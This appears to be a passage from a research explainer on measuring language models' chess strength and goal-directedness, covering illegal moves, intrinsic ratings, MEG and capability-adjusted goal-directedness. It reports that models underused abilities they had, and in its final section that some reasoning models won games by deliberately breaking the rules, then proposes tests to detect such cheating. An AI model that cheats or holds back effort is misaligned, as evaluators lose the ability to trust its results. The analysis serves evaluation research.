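3. Convert the average error into a rating with `3571 − 15413 × average error`.

For example, an average error of 0.0749 gives a rating of about 2417. Because every player's rating comes from the same fixed positions, the method partly corrects for some players having faced harder positions than others.

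#### How precise are they?

Ratings estimated from moves are no more precise than ratings from the results of well-matched games, although Regan argues that moves provide a much larger sample, since 50 games contain about 1,500 important decisions. After Regan's correction for errors in the model, one tournament with 920 analyzed moves has a rating of 2829 with a margin of ±143. A single player makes about that many moves in 30 games, and the results of 30 even games give a margin of about ±124. A nineteenth-century player with only 133 analyzed moves has a rating of 1194, with an interval from 302 to 2086.

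The method is more useful when a player wins or loses every game, because the moves still give a finite rating. In principle, it would suit o3 at medium effort, which won all its games against the random mover.

#### Can they work for language models?

Regan and Haworth fitted their method to people rated between 1600 and 2700, and the conversion formula uses only the data from 2200 upwards. The fit is uneven in the lower part of that range, where players rated 2000 get an intrinsic rating of 1909. Most language models are weaker than these players. A rating of 1000 would require an average error of 0.167, nearly twice that of a player rated 2200.

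The method also leaves out each player's first eight turns, repeated positions, and positions in which either side is more than three pawns ahead. Leaving out the opening makes sense for a language model, which may have memorized many openings. But games against a random mover soon become lopsided and would leave few moves to analyze, so testers would need closer games.

A more basic problem is that the method assumes models err as humans do, with errors becoming steadily less likely the more serious they are. A language model that no longer tracks a bishop's position correctly may give away its queen as readily as a pawn. The method also assumes that each turn is independent of the others. This is false for people, because they follow plans, but it may be closer to true for models when they are given no record of the earlier moves.

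The original method does not cover illegal moves because the engine evaluates only legal ones. A tester could add them by giving each attempt a probability h of being illegal and multiplying the probabilities of the legal moves by 1 − h. The number of illegal attempts then determines h, and only the legal moves determine s and c, so illegal moves and weak legal play are estimated separately. Selection bias remains if the model tends to make illegal moves in the positions where its legal moves would also have been worst.

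Other researchers combine move quality with game results. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) proposes a rating system in which centipawn-based scores directly influence how much a rating changes after a game. This could reduce the number of games a tester needs, but forfeits would still affect the rating through the game results.

### Letting the model choose only among legal moves

Another approach is to prevent illegal moves without changing what the model sees. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. A tester who has access to these probabilities can remove the illegal moves and scale up the rest so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a model considers four moves as Black, and a pawn on a7 makes Ra6 illegal:

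| Move | Model's probability | After removing the illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| Ra6 | 40% | 0% |
| Nf6 | 30% | 50% |
| e6 | 20% | 33% |
| Rb8 | 10% | 17% |

The total probability of legal moves, 60%, shows how well the model follows the rules in this position, and the last column shows how it plays when limited to legal moves. Games played this way can continue to their normal end, so the tester has no forfeits to exclude.

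The tester has to exclude illegal moves as whole moves, not one token at a time. Suppose the model writes the piece's letter first and starts with "R" 50% of the time. A program that only blocks impossible continuations would then force it to play Rb8, the only legal completion. The model would play Rb8 in half of its games, instead of the 17% it would get if whole moves were excluded, because the illegal move's probability would be added to that of Rb8.

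Many companies don't give access to the full set of probabilities, but a tester can get the same result by repeating the identical prompt until the model returns a legal move, as long as the temperature is above zero and the answers are independent. Acher suggested a similar solution, requesting several answers in order of preference and playing the first legal one. The model isn't told that an answer was illegal in either method, so it gets no extra information. Repeating the prompt takes about 1.15 attempts per move on average if 87% of the model's answers are legal, and more than twelve if 8% are.

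Reasoning models make this harder. They have usually chosen a move in their chain of thought before they write it as their answer. If that move is illegal, the probabilities of the alternatives may be a poor guide to which legal move the model would have chosen after further thought. Regenerating both the reasoning and the answer takes more compute but gives the model a chance to reach a different conclusion.

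The result also depends on what counts as playing strength. If a model has lost track of the board, its best legal alternative may be little better than a random move. The method then replaces an illegal move with a weak one, and a low rating may still come from poor tracking. The rating fairly describes how well the model plays when restricted to legal moves, but not how well it would play if it knew where the pieces were.

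### What a test should publish

Each method relies on a different assumption:

| Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Rating only games without illegal moves | The other games would have had similar results |
| Two-part model | The same, and the forfeit rate doesn't depend on the opponent |
| Centipawn loss, blunders and best moves | The players being compared faced similar positions |
| Intrinsic rating | The model makes the same kinds of mistakes as people |
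| Choosing only among legal moves | The model's other answers show how it would play |

Repeating the prompt until the model gives a legal move is probably the best method for a new test, because it measures full games and needs no special access to the model. For games already played, comparing the ratings with and without the forfeited games is a good start. If the two ratings are close, forfeits had little effect on the rating, although the model could still forfeit often against weaker opponents. If they are far apart, neither reliably measures playing strength.

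Some sites already publish several of the necessary figures. Chess Arena, a server where anyone can enter a model, lists each model's rating, the uncertainty of that rating, wins, draws and losses, average centipawn loss, and blunders and illegal moves per 100 moves. LLM Chess's *Leaderboard* has a separate column for how much of a game a model typically completes before stopping.

A test should publish at least these figures:

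- wins, draws and losses against each opponent, with checkmates, forfeits and timeouts counted separately
- the shares of first attempts that were illegal and malformed
- the rating with forfeits counted as losses, and the rating without the forfeited games
- blunder and best-move rates, along with the engine settings and cutoffs
- an engine's evaluation of the position at each forfeit

Complete logs, including every rejected answer and the position in which the model gave it, would be even better. Other researchers could then recalculate the ratings under a different rule, for example by completing unfinished promotions or treating "1-0" as a resignation, without paying to run the games again.

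## Does a model that plays badly pursue winning?

An opponent can predict a chess computer's next move in three ways, according to the philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*:

- The physical stance traces the electrical state of the machine until it prints a move.
- The design stance follows the program's instructions and assumes that they work as designed.
- The intentional stance asks which move would be the most rational, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has.

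The best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for anyone to predict their moves from their code in practice, so Dennett recommended the intentional stance. This means predicting the computer's moves by treating it as if it wanted to win, which makes sense if the predictions come true, whatever happens inside the machine. Goal-directedness is similarly the degree to which pursuing a given goal, here winning, explains a player's choices.

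Dennett treats the rules of chess as constraints, so the most rational move is always a legal one. Language models can break this assumption by playing illegal moves, which engines never do. Dennett notes that when a prediction fails, people revise their view of the other player's knowledge or goals before they doubt its rationality. If a model moves its rook through a pawn on a7, an opponent could assume that the model is treating the pawn as if it were on another square, in which case the move might make sense.

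Explaining an illegal move by a mistaken belief about the board only helps if the same belief also predicts the model's next few moves. If every illegal move needs a new false belief to explain it, the intentional stance has little predictive value left, and Dennett expects the predictor to return to the design stance. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct tends to answer "1-0" in lost positions, which we would expect from a program that continues game records but not from a player trying to win.

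In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) objects to the "idealized rationality" in Dennett's account and proposes a version without it. Some such change is necessary for weak chess players, because anyone who predicts that they will play the best move will usually be wrong.

### Three explanations of a poor result

Suppose a model reaches a winning endgame and lets it end in a draw. There are at least three possible explanations, and they predict different results in further tests:

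| Explanation | What a tester should find |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability to win | It also misses the win when asked to find it in a puzzle |
| It has the ability but doesn't use it | It solves the puzzle, but plays on aimlessly in the game |
| It pursues something else, such as continuing a typical game record | Its moves match what players in such records do, even when it can find better ones |

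More than one explanation can apply to the same model. A rating can't separate them, because a draw counts as half a point whatever caused it.

### Three measures in one position

Several formal measures are meant to quantify how strongly a player's choices are directed at a goal. A small endgame is enough to compare them. The model plays White, with a king on b6 and a pawn on c7, and Black has only a king on a8 (FEN: `k7/2P5/1K6/8/8/8/8/8 w - - 0 1`).

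| White's move | Result with best play |
|---|---|
| c8=Q or c8=R | Checkmate |
| Kc6 | White wins two moves later |
| c8=B, c8=N, Ka5, Ka6, Kb5 or Kc5 | Draw |
| Ka7, Kb7 or Kc7 | Illegal |

Three of the nine legal moves win and six draw. The three illegal moves would put White's king next to Black's or on top of White's own pawn.

#### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization power by the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the player achieved. The negative base-2 logarithm of that share gives the measure in bits, and each additional bit means that a random choice would do this well half as often.

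In the endgame, a third of the legal moves win, so a winning move scores log2(3), or 1.58 bits. Every legal move at least draws, so a drawing move scores 0. These scores depend on the ranking of outcomes. If immediate checkmate ranks above a slower win, c8=Q, which is checkmate, scores 2.17 bits instead of 1.58.

It also depends on what counts as a random choice. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this explicit by using the probability that the player would do as well under some default distribution. If the default is a random choice among all twelve moves in the table, and an illegal move counts as a loss, then a winning move scores 2 bits and a drawing move 0.42, so a player would get some credit just for following the rules. One reader of the post commented that choosing the default is the whole problem.

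#### Noisy-rational choice

A noisy-rational player usually picks good moves, but not always. If V(m) is the value of move m, the probability of choosing it is

```
P(m) = exp(β × V(m)) / Σ exp(β × V(k))
```

The sum runs over all available moves k. This formula is also called a softmax. When β is 0, the player chooses at random. As β grows, the player chooses the best moves more often, and when β is negative, the player prefers bad ones.

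If a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5, a player with β = 2 picks a winning move in the endgame 58% of the time, and a player with β = 5.8 picks one 90% of the time. A tester can estimate β from a player's moves, much as Regan and Haworth estimate sensitivity and consistency for human players. But a low β could mean either that the player can't tell which moves are good or that it pursues winning only weakly.

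#### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a formula. They call a player goal-directed to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal helps to predict its choices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the best noisy-rational prediction with a random guess:

```
MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log Pβ(move) − log(1/n) ) ]
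```

Here n is the number of options at each turn, the sum covers all the player's turns, E is the average over the games it plays, and the logarithms are natural. In the paper's example, a mouse can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is 0.19, and if it always does, its MEG is 0.69.

Applied to four players in the endgame, the measures give these values:

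| Player | Average optimization power | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wins | 1.58 bits | Infinite | 1.10 |
| Wins 90% of the time, otherwise draws | 1.43 bits | 5.8 | 0.70 |
| Picks a legal move at random | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Always draws | 0 bits | Minus infinity | 0.41 |

The player that always draws has a higher MEG than the random one. MacDermott and colleagues point out that consistently avoiding a goal scores like consistently pursuing it, because in both cases the goal helps to predict the player's choices. They suggest making the value negative for players that do worse than random, which would give the player that always draws a MEG of −0.41. This correction matters for weak chess players, because without it a model that reliably throws away wins could seem to be pursuing them.

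MEG measures evidence of a goal, so a low value doesn't show that a player lacks one. In MacDermott and colleagues' grid-world experiments, the MEG of players that always chose optimally fell as the task became easier, because doing well on an easy task is weak evidence of what a player is trying to do. Similarly, playing a winning move is weak evidence of trying to win if nearly every move wins. In a dead drawn position, where no move can change the result, every player has a MEG of 0.

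Applying MEG to whole games would be difficult because the value of a move depends on how the same imperfect player continues. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable for large problems. An engine's evaluation of each move is a practical substitute, but it assumes much better play afterwards than a weak model can manage.

### What one illegal move does to the formulas

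Both MEG and the noisy-rational formula work from a list of available moves. If that list contains only legal moves, an illegal move has a probability of zero for every β. A single illegal move in a thousand games would then give the whole record a log-probability of minus infinity, so no value of β could fit better than any other.

There are three ways to repair this:

- Add the illegal moves to the list and give them the value of a loss.
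- Add an error term, so that with some probability ε the player ignores the values and picks a move at random.
- Estimate separately how often a move is legal and which legal move the player chooses.

The last repair is the same as the one for intrinsic ratings. For a legal move,

```
log P(move) = log P(legal) + log P(move given legal)
```

Suppose a tester shows a model the endgame 100 times, and it answers with 80 winning moves, 10 drawing moves and 10 illegal ones. The repairs give very different results:

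| Repair | Estimated β | Predicted wins, draws and illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves lose, 3 on the list | 3.5 | 72, 26, 2 |
| Illegal moves lose, about 4,000 on the list | 9.0 | 84, 2, 14 |
| Error term, picking among the 12 moves | Infinite, with ε = 27% | 80, 13, 7 |
| Separate estimates | 5.5 | 80, 10, 10 |

Counting illegal moves as losses treats them as very bad choices. A player that finds the win 80% of the time should then almost never pick one, so the formula predicts only 2 illegal moves instead of 10. The estimate also depends on how many illegal moves the tester lists. There are about 4,000 ways to pair a starting square with a different destination, and including them all raises β from 3.5 to 9.0 even though the model's answers don't change.

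With the error term included, the model seems to be a perfect player that makes a mistake about a quarter of the time. That description would fit if the same lapses caused both its illegal moves and its draws. If it draws because it doesn't understand stalemate, β should be lower.

Estimating the two parts separately necessarily fits these figures exactly, because it uses one parameter for the illegal moves and another for the split between wins and draws. Its advantage is that the choice of list affects only the first part. Compared with a random choice among the twelve moves, the model's answers contain on average 0.07 units of evidence from following the rules and 0.61 from choosing well among the legal moves. If the list includes all 4,000 or so illegal moves, the first figure rises to more than 5, but the second doesn't change. Testers should therefore report the second figure as evidence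 of pursuing winning, and report the illegal move rate separately.

However, the separate estimate discards any information in the illegal moves. A model that tries to checkmate with a pinned queen may be pursuing a win, while one that moves its king onto its own pawn probably isn't, but the estimate treats them the same.

### Comparing results with abilities

MEG doesn't separate goals from ability, so a skilled player that wants to win will normally score higher than a weak player that wants it just as much. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its capabilities and resources to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

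```
GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)
```

A value of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, so a weak model can score 1. A value of 0 means it does no better than a random player.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To find out how well the model could measure, they gave it a separate task of estimating the height of one block. They then simulated a player that made the same estimation errors but always chose the two blocks it judged tallest.

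Most models did worse than simulated versions of themselves that made full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

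#### A version for chess

The same method could work for chess:

1. Give the model single positions and ask which moves are legal. Record its errors.
2. Show it pairs of positions and ask which is better for its side. Compare the answers with an engine's.
3. Simulate a player that makes errors of both kinds at the same rates but always picks the move it judges to be best. Have it play a few hundred games against a random mover.
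4. Have the real model and a second random mover play the same opponent.
5. Put the three scores into the formula.

If the simulated player scores 90%, the real model 60% and the random mover 50%, the model's goal-directedness is 10/40, or 0.25. The simulated player would make some illegal moves too. A model that makes many more in real games than the simulation predicts isn't using what it knows about the rules.

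Some results from ChessArena already suggest this. DeepSeek-R1 often chose illegal moves even though it knew how the pieces could move. GPT-4.1 solved fewer than half as many puzzles when it was given a list of legal moves as when it wasn't. If a random player would solve almost none, GPT-4.1's goal-directedness with the list was at most about 0.45.

The chess version has weaknesses that the blocks version mostly avoids. Everitt and colleagues assume the model knows how to combine the smaller tasks, and judging by their logs, it nearly always did. In chess, looking several moves ahead is a large part of the skill. A model that judges single positions well but can't plan would seem not to be trying. The simulation should therefore also include the model's measured errors in calculating short sequences of moves.

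Another assumption is that a model tries at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large one. If it answered the questions about single positions carelessly, the simulation would underestimate its abilities and make it look more goal-directed than it is. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so their results provide little evidence about the language models that play chess best.

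The method measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so the prompt should clearly ask it to win. Kolasani and colleagues describe the end goal of each exchange in their tests as a valid chess move. A model that takes this literally could meet the goal on every turn without ever winning a game.

### Can behaviour show what a player wants?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a more basic objection. They describe an agent by a reward, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward into behaviour and accounts for all the agent's mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Observing the agent for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent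 will do in every situation.

Suppose a model always plays Ka6 in the endgame, which is stalemate. Each of these descriptions fits:

| What the player wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Badly, because it overlooks stalemate |
| To draw | Perfectly |
| Nothing | It plays Ka6 whatever it wants |
| To play Ka6 | It does whatever it wants most at once |

Even a player that always checkmates could be one that wants to lose and always picks the worst move for that purpose.

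Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't solve this problem by choosing the simplest description. The last two descriptions in the table need little more than a record of the player's behaviour, so they are among the simplest available. Describing a player that wants to lose means reversing both the reward and the planner, which adds only a few symbols. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what the agent wants or how it plans, and can't get these from its behaviour.

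One possible answer is that the shortest description of the behaviour may itself include a goal. A list of a chess engine's moves in every position would be astronomically long. The engine's program is much shorter, and it works by searching for moves that lead to a win. Describing the engine as wanting to win is then about as short as any description can be. This is a good argument against explanations that treat an engine's moves as an arbitrary list, but it doesn't rule out the reversed player. It is also unclear what the shortest description would be for a language model with billions of parameters.

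A more practical reply is that a chess tester asks an easier question. Armstrong and Mindermann want to discover an unknown goal so that a machine can help achieve it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts this aim with Dennett's, which is only to predict behaviour. In chess, the rules define winning, so the tester can fix the goal in advance and check how well assuming the model pursues it predicts moves in new positions. The result shows how useful the assumption is, but doesn't prove that the model wants to win.

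Testing abilities separately also narrows down the possible planners. If the model correctly identifies Ka6 as stalemate when asked, "it pursues winning but overlooks stalemate" becomes a poor explanation. This still assumes that the model answers the question as well as it can.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that even a fixed goal is precise enough. They note that winning a tennis match is a different goal from winning it by some margin or within a certain time. A chess player could be trying to win, to win before a move limit, to avoid losing, or to play respectable moves, and the best move is often the same for each of these goals. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only shows how well a formal model fits the system.

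Their point about similar goals is a good reason to test several goals side by side. In the endgame, c8=Q fits both winning and avoiding defeat, but Ka6 fits only avoiding defeat. Positions where the best move depends on the goal are therefore the most informative.

Rajcic and Søgaard also show that the calculations become much harder when two agents respond to each other, since each must reason about the other's reasoning. An opponent that moves at random avoids this problem because it doesn't try to predict the model's moves. This makes it convenient for studying goals, although it is a poor opponent for measuring the strength of a good player.

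### Drawing with a random mover

Kolasani and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max play 30 games against the random mover. It never lost by failing to give a valid command or a legal move. It drew 29 games (96.7%), lost one by checkmate and won none. The games averaged 197.4 plies out of a possible 200, so most of the draws must have come from the move limit.

Illegal moves therefore can't explain this result. Qwen2.5-Max scored 48.3%, and a random mover playing against another random mover should score about 50%, so the difference between the actual and random results in Everitt and colleagues' formula is close to zero.

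This doesn't settle whether the model failed to pursue winning. If it was able to score 90%, its goal-directedness would be about −0.04, and it clearly wasn't using its abilities to win. But if it chose moves no better than a random player even at its best, the formula would divide roughly zero by zero, and the result would not be useful. The second possibility is realistic because GPT-4.1-mini found the best move no more often than chance in the same tests.

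Several checks on the existing games could help:

- Did Qwen2.5-Max win material? A player that takes the pieces its opponent gives away is probably doing more than picking legal moves.
- How often did it have a checkmate in one move, and how often did it play it?
- Does it find those same checkmates when a new prompt asks for them?

If a model finds most of the winning moves when asked but hardly ever played them in its games, it had the ability to play them and didn't use it. If it misses them in both cases, lack of skill is the better explanation.

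Simplifying the protocol raised o4-mini's score against the random mover from 73.3% to 96.7%, which is some evidence that the model had ability it wasn't using. If the higher score represents its full ability and a random player scores 50%, its goal-directedness under the standard protocol was about 0.50. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the standard protocol also requires the model to know when to request information, which is itself an ability. But its draws under that protocol don't show that it was unable to beat a random mover.

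The lack of a game record could also contribute to the draws. Without one, the model can't detect that it has been moving a rook back and forth for 40 moves, so it could keep playing the same reasonable-looking move without making progress. This can't fully explain the draws, since o3 at medium effort won all its games without a record.

### Imitating players or trying to win?

A model trained to continue game records learns to predict what players do. Most players try to win, so accurate predictions will often look like attempts to win. Several tests could distinguish predicting moves from pursuing a win.

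#### The strength of the players it learned from

A model that imitates the players in its training data should play better when those players are better. Karvonen reports that a model trained entirely on Stockfish games played 100 to 200 Elo points higher than one trained on human games. This fits imitation, but Karvonen notes that the Stockfish-trained model may also have benefited from being tested against Stockfish. Its training data also included some games against opponents that moved at random, which may have prepared it for unusual positions.

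A model could play better than the people in its training data and still only be imitating them. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% are evenly split among six mistakes. A model that reproduces these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time, but at temperature 0 it always plays the most common move, which is the best one. It can therefore beat the players it imitates without any goal beyond predicting their moves, because no single mistake is as common as the best move.

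This fits Acher's finding that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had a lower rating at a higher temperature. However, adding randomness would also weaken a player that was trying to win, so the drop is only weak evidence of imitation.

#### The history of the game

A player that wants to win should choose its move based only on the current position, except where one of the few rules that depend on earlier moves applies. An imitator should also consider how well the players have played so far. Carlini's puzzle results fit imitation better, since GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved only about half as many puzzles when an absurd sequence of moves led to the position.

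For comparison, Karvonen had Stockfish level 2 play level 0 in sets of 5,000 games. Level 2 won 81.2% of them from the normal starting position, 81.2% after 20 random moves and 77.9% after 40, so the random moves had little effect on its advantage. The two experiments measure different things, but the contrast suggests that Carlini's model relied on more than the current position.

A cleaner test would be to give the model the same position and moves under two game headers, one describing grandmasters and one describing beginners, and ask for the next move. A model that pursues winning should play equally well under both, while a model that imitates the players described should play worse under the beginners' header. Acher compared only headers that described strong players, so that comparison can't settle the question.

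#### Changes that shouldn't matter

Other tests change how a task looks but not how hard it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies such tests to a language model agent and finds that the agent's behaviour was robust to these changes, though irrelevant cues that resembled goals could influence it. In chess, a tester could swap the colours and turn the board around. The best move stays the same apart from its notation, but the new position may be much less common in game records. If the model's moves became much worse, that would suggest it relies on familiar patterns.

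The same paper also looks for information about the goal in the agent's internal activations, partly because poor behaviour may reflect only poor ability. In chess, a tester could train a probe on the model's activations to predict whether the model is winning. A successful probe wouldn't show that the model is trying to win, since a model that imitates players well also needs this information to predict when they resign. The tester would have to alter the information inside the network and see whether the model's choices changed as they should for a player trying to win.

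#### Similar ratings, different goals

A player's rating is weak evidence of which goal it pursues. In the Lichess-scale standings of mid-November 2026, a program called survival-bot was rated 1669, with 39 wins, 41 losses and 34 draws. The standings don't include its method for choosing moves, but its name suggests that it tries to avoid losing. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues game records, had almost the same rating, 1643, and drew a similar share of its games (33%, compared with 30% for survival-bot).

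A chess program that tries to avoid losing and a language model that predicts text would be nearly indistinguishable by rating or draw rate. A position that offers a choice between a safe draw and a risky attempt to win would distinguish them better. The program should take the draw, while the language model should play whatever strong players usually choose.

### Would the illegal moves help if the rules allowed them?

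Some reasoning models have won games by breaking the rules, so an illegal move isn't always a mistake. A tester can look for signs of deliberate cheating by checking whether a model's illegal moves would have helped it.

For each illegal move, the tester places the piece on the square the model named and has an engine evaluate the new position. The tester should compare the result with other illegal moves by the same piece, since moving a queen anywhere on the board will often win something by chance. Engines can't evaluate positions in which a king is missing or the player to move can capture one, so these need separate treatment.

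In the endgame above, none of the three illegal moves helps White. Two would let Black capture White's king, and the third removes White's only pawn. One of the eight illegal moves that Acher examined also captured a pawn of the model's own colour. Such moves are hard to explain as attempts to gain an advantage.

Illegal moves that do help could have two different causes. The model may have the board wrong, in which case the move is a sensible attempt to win in the position it has in mind. Or it may have the right position and break the rule anyway. Three kinds of evidence would help to tell these apart:

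- **What the model knows:** In a separate prompt, the tester asks whether the move is legal. If the model reliably answers no but still plays it, a mistaken board is a less likely explanation.
- **When it happens:** Deliberate rule-breaking should be most common when legal moves offer little hope. Errors in tracking the board should depend more on how complicated the position is and how long the game has lasted.
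- **What it costs:** The tester can tell the model that an illegal move means a retry in some games and an immediate loss in others. A player that breaks rules to win should do so less often when it costs the game.

The last test needs careful interpretation because a warning may also make a model check its moves more thoroughly. If a model played fewer illegal moves after a warning, that would suggest it could have avoided some of them all along, but not that it had played them on purpose. Deliberate rule-breaking would be a much better explanation if the model cut back only on illegal moves that helped it.
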